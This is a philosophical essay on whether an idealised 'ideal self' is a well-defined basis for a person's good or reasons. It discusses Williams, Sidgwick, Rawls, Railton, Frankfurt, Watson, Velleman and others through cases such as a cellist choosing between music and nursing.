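# Whether "the person I wish I were" is a well-defined concept

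## Why philosophers appeal to an ideal self, and what would make it well-defined

In ethics and the theory of practical reason, an ideal self is an improved version of an actual person, with more knowledge, better reasoning and a more vivid sense of what each of her options would be like. Many philosophers hold that what is good for her, or what she has reason to do, depends on what this improved version of her would want. These theories, called idealised-preference accounts, contrast the ideal self with the actual self, the person as she is now, with her present beliefs, desires and conflicts. The idea also appears outside academic ethics. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, appeals to what we would want if we were, among other things, "more the people we wished we were".

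All these accounts depend on the assumption that a phrase like "the person I wish I were" refers to somebody, or at least to a definite set of wishes. This assumption is easy to accept in the simple cases that make the accounts attractive, but much harder to accept in the cases where people most want guidance.

### From mistaken wants to an ideal self

In the best-known simple case, from *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams (1981) imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams is drawn to both answers when he asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. If the man drinks, his desire and his belief explain why, and he acts rationally relative to his false belief. Yet it is very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks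 he has one. Williams sides with the second view and concludes that a desire gives a person no reason for an act if the desire itself depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that the act would serve it. The man's desire to drink what is in this bottle fails the first condition because it depends on a false belief. His desire for gin does not, but it fails the second because drinking from this bottle would not satisfy it.

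Conversely, a person can have a reason that he knows nothing about, because some fact would move him if he learned it. Williams thinks the unknown fact has to bear fairly closely and immediately on what the person is doing, since otherwise we would say only that he *would* have a reason if he knew. He leaves open how close the connection must be.

So "what I want" has already given way to "what I would want if I had the facts right". In the petrol case the change is tiny, because the man already likes gin and only one of his beliefs needs correcting. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes someone who would love pineapple but has no desire for it because she has never tasted it, not because she has a mistaken belief. Williams adds that someone may want a thing only because he has not imagined concretely what it would be like, and may lose the desire once he does. Deliberation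 can also change a person's aims, when he has to decide which of two conflicting concerns matters more to him, or what would count as an entertaining evening.

Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how definitions of a person's good have grown more demanding in response to objections. The simplest definition is that something is good for me if and only if I desire it. But I might desire a drug because I don't know about its long-term harm, so the next version requires full knowledge of the thing and its consequences. Facts are little help to a person who can't understand them, so the definition also requires the capacity to do so. A person choosing between two films may know all about both and still not know what effect each would have on her, so it requires experience as well. Finally, it requires competence in fitting means to ends. Each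 addition answers a real difficulty, but together they make my good depend on the desires of someone who knows about all the possible lives open to me, can understand what she knows, has experienced every one of those lives, and reasons without error. Philosophers call the knowledge involved "full information": knowledge of every fact relevant to a choice, usually including what each possible life would be like to live.

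Philosophers have two reasons to appeal to an ideal self rather than say that certain things are good for people whatever they want. The first, according to Shemmer, is that they despaired of finding a notion of goodness independent of desire. Attempts kept failing, and from Hobbes onward major philosophers based the good on what we desire. The second is the thought that a standard for a person has to start from that person's own concerns. Williams borrows from Henry James the story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no sound deliberation that started from his own concerns would lead him to join. Williams finds it very plausible that all claims of this kind, which ascribe a reason to a man regardless of his motivations, are false. If he is right, a standard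 for Owen has to start from what Owen cares about. An ideal self seems to provide such a standard while still correcting Owen's mistakes.

### The common pattern, from Sidgwick to Smith

Idealised-preference accounts start with the actual self, A, and apply an idealisation procedure, P, which is a specified set of changes such as more information, fewer errors or more reflection. The result is an ideal self, P(A). The accounts then base their verdict for A on what P(A) wishes.

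actual self → idealisation procedure → ideal self → the ideal self's wishes → verdict for the actual self

Philosophers disagree about what belongs in P, and about whether the verdict concerns a person's good or her reasons for action.

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907), began with ordinary lapses, such as a man drinking champagne that is sure to disagree with him, or taking revenge when his true interest lies in reconciliation. Such a man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so Sidgwick idealised imagination as well as foresight. He defined a man's good on the whole as what the man would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Sidgwick specified what the man would desire now because some conduct changes a man's desires so thoroughly that he never regrets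 it, and he did not want "the life of a contented pig" to count as good merely because the man ends up content with it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999; first published 1971), John Rawls applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. Principles of rational choice first remove the inferior plans. For example, if Paris offers everything you want from Rome and something more, they rule out going to Rome. Several plans usually remain, and the one that determines a person's good is the one he would choose if he had full information, made no errors of reasoning, and carefully reviewed what it would be like to carry out each plan.

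Richard Brandt emphasized vividness in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person confronts his desires with all the available relevant information, picturing it repeatedly and as vividly as possible at the right moments. Brandt considered the desires that survive this process rational and used them to define "good", a definition David Velleman (1988) later examined.

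In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton defined a person's non-moral good as what their ideal self, with complete factual knowledge and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, would want their actual self to want. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gave an account of reasons instead of well-being, starting from a view much like Williams's. As Jason Hills explains in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, Smith added the requirement that a fully rational person's desires form a coherent and justifiable whole, as well as rest on true beliefs. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith argues that his earlier book was wrong about what opens our most basic desires to reasoned criticism, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

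These procedures may not produce the same ideal self for the same person. Vividly rehearsing the facts might leave two of her desires in conflict, whereas Smith's coherence requirement would require her to revise one of them.

### Two uses of an ideal self

People appeal to a better self in two ways. A man about to send an angry letter may ask what he would think of it after a night's sleep. He trusts his rested self's judgment more than his angry self's, so he treats its likely opinion as evidence, or as a rule of thumb. A philosopher who defines a person's good by her ideal self's wishes makes a much stronger claim, that something is good for her *because* her ideal self would want it for her. Sobel describes this as the difference between desires that merely track what is good for a person and desires that ground it.

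An analogy of David Enoch's, which Sobel reports, illustrates the contrast. Fresh batteries make a watch a better guide to the time because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery could not make the watch wrong. Enoch used the analogy to argue against idealised-preference accounts, but the difference between tracking a fact and determining it matters even if his argument fails.

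Railton's position is harder to classify than those of most of his allies. He imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. His fully informed counterpart, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to want clear fluids. Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and that these facts explain Lonnie-Plus's wishes, not the other way round. He also describes a measurement problem, in which giving someone all that knowledge may disturb the interests we want to observe. This sounds like the evidential use of an ideal self, but Railton identifies the relevant facts as the ones Lonnie-Plus would draw on in deciding what to want in Lonnie's place. If Lonnie-Plus would reach no definite view, or could reach several, it is no longer clear which facts about Lonnie settle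 what is good for him. Railton therefore needs a well-defined ideal self almost as much as someone who thinks the ideal self's wishes alone determine what is good.

Vagueness does much less harm to the evidential use than to the grounding use. The man with the letter need not say exactly how rested or wise his better self is, because nearly any improved version of him would give the same advice. If two imagined selves disagree, he has mixed evidence about a question that still has an answer, as he would about the time if two watches were ten minutes apart. On the grounding use, what the ideal self would want determines what is good for the actual person, so there is no further fact for the ideal self to get right or wrong. If there is no answer to what she would want, nothing makes the option good or bad for the actual person. If there are two answers, the account gives conflicting verdicts,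 and rewording the definition changes what is good for people when it should change only how well we can find out.

A definition can be somewhat vague and still work. "Tall" has no sharp boundary, yet some people are tall, and if two holidays are about equally good, an account is right to leave the choice between them open. Vagueness becomes a problem when it affects cases where we are confident that one option is better, or choices that shape a whole life. Shemmer therefore insists that any acceptable reading of Railton's view give a determinate account of the person's well-being.

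### Four conditions

Mathematicians have a test for whether a problem has been properly set, and it applies well outside mathematics. In the early twentieth century Jacques Hadamard, a French mathematician who worked on the equations of physics, called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, if there is only one, and if a slight change in the data changes the solution only slightly. The third condition can fail even when the first two hold. Suppose we want the steady temperature of a flat plate, and we prescribe along one edge both the temperature and the rate at which it changes as one moves inward. If both are zero, the temperature is zero throughout. If the edge temperature stays at zero but the rate varies along the edge as sin(20*x*)/20, which never exceeds 0.05, the solution one unit into the plate is a wave about 600,000 high.

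Hadamard was writing about equations. The philosophers above do not put their question in his terms, and carrying his test over to persons is a device of exposition, useful because it keeps apart objections that otherwise run together. On this usage an ideal self is well-defined if it meets three conditions:

- *Existence*: the procedure leads to a possible person who has wishes about the matter in hand.
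- *Uniqueness*: it leads to only one such person, or, if to several, they all wish the same.
- *Stability*: small changes in the definition of the ideal self make only small changes in what it wants.

The definition of the ideal self here corresponds to Hadamard's data. The parallel is loose in one respect, because mathematicians can measure exactly how far apart two sets of data are, but nobody has a comparable measure for definitions of a person. "Small" therefore has only its ordinary meaning here.

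Ruth, a hypothetical young cellist, has to choose between a post in a touring orchestra and a place at a nursing school. She loves playing, but she admires nurses and wishes she cared less about applause. Unable to decide, she asks what the person she wishes she were would choose.

Even the requirement that an ideal self exist might not be met. On the fullest definitions, Ruth's ideal self knows from the inside what it is like to have nursed for thirty years and also what it is like to have done nothing but play. If having one outlook rules out having the other, nobody fits that description. Even if such a person is possible, they might be unable to rank the two lives. Rawls assumes that his deliberator can say of any two plans which he prefers or that he is indifferent, and that his preferences never run in a circle.

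Even if a suitably informed Ruth exists, there may be more than one. Rawls points out that choosing an occupation is partly choosing one's later desires, since each occupation brings its own pattern of wants. If Ruth would come to favour nursing by imagining the ward first, and music by imagining the concert hall first, then two ideal selves fit the definition equally well and give opposite answers. Rawls saw that several plans might be equally eligible, but in a footnote he assumes, for simplicity, that the person would choose one and only one. That simplification is fair in a book about justice, but Ruth needs to know whether it is true of her.

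Suppose there is exactly one ideal Ruth, defined as Ruth without any wish for applause, and she strongly prefers nursing. Now change the definition so that a faint trace of the wish remains. If the new ideal Ruth prefers the orchestra just as strongly, stability fails, because the verdict depends on a detail that Ruth had no reason to settle either way. A different choice alone would not show this. Ruth has to choose one career or the other, so if her ideal self is close to indifferent, some slight adjustment will change her choice while barely changing what she wants. Stability fails only when a slight change in the definition turns a strong preference into its opposite.

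A fourth condition is authority, meaning that the ideal self's wishes have the standing to settle what the actual self should value or do. An ideal self can be well-defined and still lack it. Suppose the first three conditions are met, so that there is one ideal Ruth and she firmly wants nursing on every reasonable wording. The actual Ruth may still reply that this woman no longer loves music as she does, and ask why a stranger's preference should decide her life. Similarly, "whatever my grandmother would have picked" might meet the first three conditions, but few people would think that it settled Ruth's career.

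Sidgwick thought that one could describe a person's good on the whole entirely in terms of actual or hypothetical facts, without appealing to any "dictate of Reason". He added a separate claim, closer to common sense, that the calm desire for that good is authoritative when another desire conflicts with it.

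## What it is to wish to be a different kind of person

Ruth asks what the person she wishes she were would choose, and the answer depends on what she is wishing for. People who say "I wish I were a different kind of person" may be expressing quite different attitudes, some of which provide a philosopher with much less material than others for constructing an ideal self.

### Traits, desires, role models and aspirations

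The simplest wish is for a trait, as in "I wish I were braver". A trait is compatible with many sets of preferences. Firefighters and burglars both need courage, and what a brave person does with it depends on what else she wants. It is also unclear what the wisher wants to change, since some brave people feel little fear and others feel a lot but act anyway.

Ruth's wish to care less about applause is more specific because it concerns one of her desires. Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, a notion Harry Frankfurt made famous in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug and also wants to stay off it. Both desires are first-order because they concern the drug. But the addict also wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this a second-order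 volition, a desire for a certain desire to determine what one does. If the addict gives in to the craving, he acts on a will he does not want to have. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, because it doesn't care which of its desires moves it.

Wanting to have a desire differs from wanting to act on it. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) retells Frankfurt's example of a man who is curious about what it is like to crave heroin. He wants the craving but may not want it to affect what he does. If we built his ideal self just by granting this wish, that self would want heroin, and a theory that took its wants at face value would imply that the man should take heroin, even though he was only curious about the craving.

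Suppose instead that Ruth admires a particular nurse. In *Motivation by Ideal*, Velleman (2002) points out that admiration, unlike an ordinary desire, has no goal. Admiring someone naturally leads to imagining oneself as like her, without calculating how to become so. A role model does have a full set of preferences, about politics and breakfast as well as patients. But Ruth admires the nurse for her steadiness with frightened people and doesn't want to share her taste in music, so Ruth still has to say which of the nurse's preferences belong in the ideal.

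In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who are trying to acquire values that they do not yet grasp. A student may take a music class to learn to love classical music. She can't yet hear what is worth loving in it, and she knows that her idea of its value is inadequate. If Ruth aspires to be a nurse in this way, she can't say what her ideal self cares about, beyond "whatever good nurses see in nursing". She expects to correct her description of that self as she gets closer to it.

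None of these attitudes is the same as believing that one ought to be different. Riggle observes in *Personal Ideals as Metaphors* that a person might think she should be meek and kind but find an ideal of irreverence irresistible. "The person I wish I were" can therefore differ from "the person I think I should be."

### Filling in the rest of the person

Wishes about oneself are incomplete. "I wish I were braver" doesn't specify the wisher's taste in food or her loyalty to her friends, and it specifies very little about what she would do for a living. Ruth's wish to care less about applause likewise leaves open whether she would still love the cello as much, since the two loves may have developed together. We need a rule for filling in the rest of ideal Ruth before we can say whether she would choose the orchestra or the nursing school.

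The obvious rule is to change as little as possible, so that ideal Ruth cares less about applause but is otherwise as much like Ruth as she can be. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis used a similar idea to explain sentences about what would have happened. Roughly, "if I had struck the match, it would have lit" is true if, of the possible situations in which I strike the match, it lights in those most like the actual one. Changing as little as possible keeps the ideal self recognisable, which may reassure someone who doubts that a stranger's preferences should matter to her. But the rule rests on several assumptions.

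The phrase "the person I wish I were" assumes that, of all the versions of the wisher who fit the wish, one is closest to the actual wisher. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), Lewis asks us to suppose that a printed line less than an inch long were longer than an inch. Whatever length we imagine, 1 + *x* inches, a length of 1 + *x*/2 would be closer to the actual one, so no length is the closest. Bravery may work in the same way. If so, for every braver version of a timid man there is another whose gain in courage is half as large, so no braver version is the closest and his ideal self does not exist. We could ignore very small differences, but then the closest braver version is so slightly braver that he would act almost exactly as the timid man does. To avoid both results, the wisher has to say how brave he wants to be, which people seldom do.

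The rule also assumes that there is a measure of how alike two people are. Suppose the timid man is patient with people and careful with money. One braver version of him loses some patience but stays careful, while another stays patient but starts to gamble. Which version is nearer to him depends on whether his patience or his care with money is more central to who he is. That is partly a question about what matters in his life, which is the kind of question he hoped his ideal self would answer.

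We also assume that we can change one trait and leave the others alone. The man's timidity and his tact may both come from his close attention to what other people think of him. If so, we could make him bolder and keep his tact only by giving the tact a new source. We could instead weaken his attention to what others think, but that would make him ruder as well as bolder. Each version preserves something about him, so we can't choose between them by asking for as little change as possible. Either version also keeps every fault he didn't think to wish away.

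These difficulties matter less when the unwanted feature has few connections with the rest of the person. If we remove a smoker's craving for tobacco, the resulting person will decline the next cigarette almost regardless of what else we assume about him. But Ruth's love of applause may be tied to her friendships, her memories of childhood and her reasons for practising, so different ways of removing it could produce women with different careers.

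### Ideals as fictions and as metaphors

Perhaps a single wish has too little content, and we should consider personal ideals instead. A personal ideal is a person's conception of the kind of person she wants to be, and some people keep one for decades. Velleman and Riggle disagree about what kind of thought it is.

For Velleman, an ideal is an image of someone else, or a currently untrue image of oneself, that one can get carried away with enacting. He thinks the simpler view, that an ideal is a description and moves us because we want to fit it, usually gets the motive wrong. Someone who gives money away in order to resemble generous people is not acting from generosity, so she fails to resemble them in the respect she cares about. She would do better to imagine that she is generous and act the part, drawing on whatever real tenderness she has.

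Velleman's main example is a colleague who studied rational choice and could not give up smoking. The benefits of the next cigarette always outweighed its harms, because he could just as well quit after it. He finally quit by not thinking of himself as a smoker. Velleman suggests that the colleague pretended to have no craving and no liking for the taste, so that lighting up would have made no sense in the story he was acting out. He treated the discomforts of withdrawal as odd irritations to ignore, whereas a smoker trying to quit would have seen them as hardships to face. This was irrational in one respect, since he was ignoring real reasons, but it made him a less conflicted person.

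A fiction like this specifies a few preferences, such as the imaginary non-smoker's lack of desire for a cigarette. The fiction leaves the rest open, much as *Hamlet* leaves open what the prince liked to eat, and the person playing the part has to improvise.

Velleman's account also suggests a reason not to treat the imagined character as an adviser. He and his wife sparred for years in Tae Kwon Do classes, where, he says, students imagine themselves entirely as enemies while they fight, but are kept from doing harm by their real respect for one another, which they have put out of mind. A student who consulted only the character would be consulting someone who lacks that respect and wants to disable his training partner. Sparring is make-believe rather than the pursuit of an ideal, but Velleman thinks that ideals work by the same mechanism. A person can likewise benefit from imagining a fearless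 or tireless self while her ordinary caution restrains her, but the imagined self, lacking that caution, might be a poor judge of how she should live.

Riggle compares ideals to metaphors instead. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he keeps in mind all that he knows about her rather than pretending that she is a ball of gas, and the comparison draws his attention to some of what he knows. An art student who thinks "I am an artist" similarly keeps her whole self in view and notices how she already resembles an artist, which makes the remaining gap seem possible to close. A harsh man whose ideal is kindness comes to appreciate the little kindness he has and lets it influence his toughness, whereas Velleman's pretender would have to put his harshness out of mind. Riggle accepts a limitation of his view, which is that an ideal works only if the person already resembles it in some way. Someone who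 knows that she is hopelessly clumsy can join a softball team, but Riggle thinks that athletic excellence is not a fitting ideal for her.

A metaphorical ideal leaves no traits unspecified, because the rest of the person stays as she is. But for the same reason, it does not describe a second person with her own preferences. It highlights some of the actual person's aims but does not determine how much each should count against the others.

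Which aims stand out also depends on the context. In talk about love, "Juliet is the sun" means that she is the centre of Romeo's world, while in talk about a sports team it means that the other players revolve around her. Riggle's own ideal includes being a philosopher, a husband, a skater and a musician. He doubts that any coherent fictional character could be all of these at once, and counts this against Velleman. He grants that even as a metaphor the ideal brings out aims he can't all pursue at the same moment, but says that this is rarely a problem, because being at the skate park or in the classroom makes some of them more salient than others. That seems right about how to spend an afternoon, but Ruth is deciding whether to spend her life in concert halls or on hospital wards, so she can't rely on her surroundings to bring out the relevant part of her ideal.

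Both philosophers were explaining how ideals motivate people, and an ideal can do that without settling most questions about what the ideal self would prefer. Neither set out to list those preferences. Anyone who wants the full list has to add a rule for completing it, with assumptions like those behind the nearest-person rule.

### Whether the wish outranks the desire it condemns

Suppose a wish is definite enough to use. An addict wants to be rid of his craving, so we remove the craving from his ideal self and keep the wish. These two attitudes conflict, and we need a reason for favouring the wish, even if that choice seems natural.

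Frankfurt argues that the addict identifies with the desire to abstain because his second-order volition supports it, and that this makes the desire more truly his own than the craving. Watson replies that second-order volitions are just more desires, so adding them to the conflict doesn't give any desire a special place. A person might not care which of her second-order desires wins, and would then be a wanton about those. Appealing to third-order desires raises the same problem.

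Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He held that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to ask further questions does not explain why this desire should represent the person. Frankfurt developed the idea further in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), as Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014) note in *Desires and Beliefs*. There he compares the committed person to someone who checks a sum and stops once he is confident that more checking would give the same result. Stopping then isn't arbitrary. But a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it, and if a theory defines a person's good by her ideal self's wishes, there is no independent answer for her commitment to match. The comparison also doesn't apply to people like Ruth, who are not confident that their commitments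 would survive further reflection.

Watson's own view is that a desire's standing depends on where it comes from. He distinguishes wanting a thing from valuing it. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath and yet see no reason at all to do it. Her values are the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, say define a good and defensible life. Because she condemns the act by those values, she also wants the urge to have no effect, so her second-order wish is a by-product of a first-order judgment. This explains better than Frankfurt's account why we side with the unwilling addict, who presumably has a view about what the drug is doing to his life.

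A case from the recent literature on idealised preferences tests the two explanations. A man wants a co-worker to suffer, and he also wants to stop wanting this. Most of us would leave the malice out of his ideal self. But his conflict would also end if he kept the malice and lost the wish to be rid of it, so knowing only that he has one desire about another gives us no reason to remove the malice instead. Watson's explanation gives us a reason if the man thinks cruelty is wrong.

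But suppose the man objects to his malice only because it keeps him awake. Watson notes that having an unsatisfied desire can be a reason to get rid of it, either by satisfying it or by taking a cold shower. Seeing his co-worker suffer might help the sleepless man as much as losing his malice would. His wish has the same form as that of the man who hates cruelty, but there is much less reason to let it shape an ideal self.

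A wish to be a different kind of person may rest on principle and still not deserve to override the desires it condemns. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty because he was raised to believe that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets off to turn Jim in, finds he can't, and blames his own weakness. Jonathan Bennett brought the episode into philosophy in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). If we asked Huck just after he failed to turn Jim in what kind of person he wished he were, he might well describe a boy with enough backbone to do it. Under a rule that such wishes override the desires they condemn, Huck would lose his sympathy for Jim, which most readers consider the best thing about him.

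Watson partly answers this by pointing out that some attitudes come only from upbringing, such as a woman's aversion to divorce when she sees no justification for staying married. She may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about it, but the aversion is not one of her values. If Huck's guilt were like this, his values might favor helping Jim. But Huck seems to believe the principle behind his guilt, and would probably state it in a cool moment. By Watson's definition, that makes the principle one of his values, and his sympathy for Jim conflicts with it. One could reply that a better-informed Huck would give up the principle. Perhaps he would, but then he would change because of the information, not because of the rank of his wish. *It's Easy Being Free*, a discussion of theories like Frankfurt's, makes the general point that a person in conflict can revise her second-order volition to fit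 her first-order one, and that this may be the more rational course.

Wishes about oneself still matter a great deal. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that they are part of commitment. Someone devoted to ending world poverty also wants to go on caring about it, and a good friend takes steps to keep her affection alive. A person who did not care what she valued would have no such commitments and would never deliberately shape herself. This is a good reason to include such wishes in an account of a person's good. It doesn't show that they should take priority in every conflict, and Huck's case suggests that they sometimes should not.

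### Rosati's objection and preferences that change

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati criticises full-information theories of a person's good. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, one of Rosati's complaints is that such theories cannot properly address questions about what kind of person to be. They identify a person with her current motivational system (all the desires and dispositions that now move her), and her ideals may conflict with that system. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone facing this choice has to decide whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or suppress them. A theory that starts from her current sensibilities seems to take for granted what she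 is trying to decide.

Beaulieu replies that personal ideals belong to the motivational system. Ruth's wish to care less about applause is one of her motives, so a theory that starts from her motives already includes that wish. Riggle's account supports him, since Riggle holds that a self-image that never motivates is an idle fantasy rather than an ideal.

The reply shows that a full-information theory can take personal ideals into account, but leaves open how much weight to give them. If Ruth's ideal is one motive among many, a strong love of applause may outweigh a faint wish to be free of it, and her ideal self may keep the trait she is ashamed of. If the ideal always overrides her other motives, defenders of the theory need the justification that Watson could not find in Frankfurt, and they have to accept the result for Huck.

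Beaulieu also argues that the changes a person would undergo in becoming fully informed are beneficial. But whether a change of motives benefits someone can depend on which motives we judge it by. Voorhoeve develops this problem by distinguishing limited from extended preferences. A person's limited preferences rank situations while her tastes and values stay fixed. Her extended preferences rank combinations of a situation with the tastes and values she would have in it. Two food lovers may enjoy the same dishes, and so have the same limited preferences over menus, but only one of them would gladly exchange her love of food for a love of music.

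Voorhoeve's main character, Paul, is a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker, with a banker's values and no appreciation of art. Paul scores each possible life by his present extended preferences. The best life, success as an artist with an artist's values, gets 1, and the worst, struggling as an artist with a banker's values, gets 0. Voorhoeve sets the scores in between with lotteries. Paul would be indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. The life of a successful banker with a banker's values scores only 0.3, but if Paul became that banker, he would score it 1.

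One way to measure Paul's welfare is to judge each life by the values he would have while living it. Becoming a banker is then an improvement, from 0.8 to 1, although before the change he thinks it would be a disaster. This method gives too little weight to his interest in what he becomes.

Another way is to judge every life by the values Paul has at the start. Becoming a banker then lowers his score from 0.8 to 0.3. But if he becomes one anyway and is delighted, the theory implies that he would be better off becoming an artist again, by standards he no longer accepts. Averaging his values over the years combines the two faults. After thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, it implies that Paul would benefit from evening classes in art appreciation, even though he now sees no value in them.

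One can object that the first comparison assumes a score of 1 on the banker's scale means as much as a score of 1 on the artist's. But the two disagree even without the numbers, since the artist ranks his own life above the successful banker's, and the banker thinks no life could be better than his own. More information would not reconcile them, because Voorhoeve stipulates that Paul would have all these preferences after ideal deliberation with full relevant information. He also stipulates that no coercion or manipulation caused the change. The problem arises only when extended preferences change. If a woman who cares only about pleasure switches from fish to steak, this poses no problem for the theory, because she ranks both dinners by the same standard before and after. Voorhoeve concludes that we should look for a measure of welfare based on a list of goods that people with different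 values can all recognise, including the conditions that allow them to keep or develop the values they want.

"The person I wish I were" must therefore specify when the wish is held. Sidgwick did this when he defined a man's good by what he would desire *now* with full foresight. If "now" is fixed at the moment of choice, Paul the banker is still judged by the artist's standard. If "now" always means the present, the same banking career is bad for Paul before he begins it and as good as any life could be once he is in it.

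## Copying the ideal self or taking its advice

Suppose Ruth has settled which person she wishes she were and fixed the date of the wish. She still has to decide how to use that person as a guide. She could copy her ideal self by doing what that woman would do, or take her advice by doing what that woman would want Ruth to do. The two policies sometimes lead to opposite acts.

### Two readings and a squash match

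Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, compares the policies as accounts of reasons for action, under the names "exemplar model" and "advisor model". With A for the actual self and P(A) for the ideal self, they come to this:

- *Exemplar reading*: A has a reason to do something if and only if P(A) would want to do it in P(A)'s own situation.
- *Advisor reading*: A has a reason to do something if and only if P(A) would want A, as A actually is, to do it in A's situation.

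P(A)'s situation may match A's in every outward respect, but it includes P(A)'s knowledge and self-control in place of A's.

In *Internal Reasons* (1995), Michael Smith argued for the advisor reading with a case adapted from Watson. A woman loses a game of squash so humiliatingly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands, so on the exemplar reading she has a reason to do the same. But she is too angry to control herself and would hit her opponent if she walked over. Her ideal self knows this and would want her to leave the court and calm down.

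The advisor clearly gives the better recommendation. Philip Pettit and Smith, in a later paper that Tubert quotes, go further and hold that the player has "no reason at all" to walk over and shake hands. That is harder to accept, because if a friend could hold her arm and make the walk safe, she ought to accept the help and shake hands. This suggests that courtesy to her opponent counted for something all along. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) similarly argues that the standards that would govern a fully rational and strong-willed person keep some independent weight for people who fall short of them. On that view, the player who sensibly walks off has still left something undone, and might apologise the next day.

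Tubert replies that advice has to respect what the advisee can do. Nobody advises a friend to open her wings and fly to work. This is a good reply if the player can't stop herself from hitting her opponent. If she could restrain herself but wouldn't, "I would only hit her" sounds more like an excuse than a circumstance the advice should allow for, and an advisor who took all her predictable failings as given would release her from any duty she was likely to fail at. The advisor reading therefore needs a line between what the actual self can't do and what she merely won't do, and people often disagree about where that line falls in cases of temper and temptation.

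### The conditional fallacy

The exemplar reading goes wrong in the squash case because it makes a common mistake that Shope (1978) described in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. Philosophers make this mistake when they define something by what would happen under a certain condition and forget that bringing about the condition may change the thing they are defining. Suppose a green chameleon is sitting in the dark and would turn red as soon as anyone switched on a light. If we define its colour as the colour it would look in good light, we have to call it red, although it is green.

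Robert Johnson later defined the conditional fallacy in a way that fits theories of reasons more closely (quoted in Hyun 2015, *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*). On his version, a definition commits the fallacy when it misses an obvious case of the thing being defined because the "if" part of its conditional rules out the "then" part. For example, Ruth has never worked on a hospital ward, and she has an excellent reason to spend a week on one before choosing. On the exemplar reading, she has this reason only if a fully informed Ruth would want to spend the week there to find out what it is like. But a fully informed Ruth already knows what it is like, so she lacks the want that was supposed to show that Ruth has the reason.

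This is a serious defect because many of our reasons for acting depend on our shortcomings. People have reason to ask questions, practise, write things down and keep away from the casino, but an ideal self needs to do none of these. Someone who consults an ideal self is also likely to need this kind of advice.

Tubert points out a problem with trying to save the exemplar reading by putting the ideal self in exactly the actual self's circumstances, including the bad temper. We would then have to imagine what a person who deliberates soundly would do when she is not deliberating soundly. In Ruth's case, we would have to imagine a woman who knows everything about hospital wards and also doesn't know what they are like.

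Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, nevertheless defends the exemplar reading and thinks it can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. Williams and his followers wanted a person's reasons to be capable of moving her, and Johnson argues that the advisor reading loses this. On the exemplar reading, her reasons move at least her rational self, but on the advisor reading, there may be no self, actual or rational, who wants to do the recommended act. For example, the angry player is advised to leave the court, but she wants to hit her opponent, and her calm counterpart has no temper to cool and so no need to leave.

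Sobel made a similar point in 2001 with an imaginary food. Anyone who tastes it is glad to have done so but never wants to taste it again. A man who hasn't tried it has a reason to, but his ideal self, who has tried it, has none. Sobel calls such reasons fragile because people lose them when they become fully informed. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, answers that a fragile reason can still motivate someone. The man could learn, before trying the food, that it is worth trying once. The player could likewise notice how angry she is and leave for that reason. This seems right, and it restores the connection between reasons and motivation, though the person motivated is somewhere between the actual self and the ideal self, having learned one relevant fact.

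### How Lonnie's advisor reaches his view

Railton's definition of a person's good uses the advisor reading. In his example, Lonnie is a dehydrated traveller who craves milk, and Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with full information. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants in his own position, because the answers can differ. Lonnie-Plus presumably wants no more information, since he already has all of it, but he might well want Lonnie to look for some.

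Lonnie-Plus knows that clear fluids would quickly help Lonnie's stomach and his homesickness, but also how distasteful Lonnie would find them. He weighs that distaste against the harm of staying dehydrated and favours the fluids.

In the case as described, copying Lonnie-Plus would have served Lonnie as well as taking his advice, because a dehydrated Lonnie-Plus would drink clear fluids too. With more detail, copying and taking advice can lead to different actions. Lonnie has a reason to see a doctor that Lonnie-Plus lacks, because Lonnie-Plus already knows the diagnosis. Or suppose that Lonnie-Plus, who can imagine every drink in the world, has come to like a bitter mineral water that Lonnie couldn't keep down. If Lonnie copied him, he would order it and be sick.

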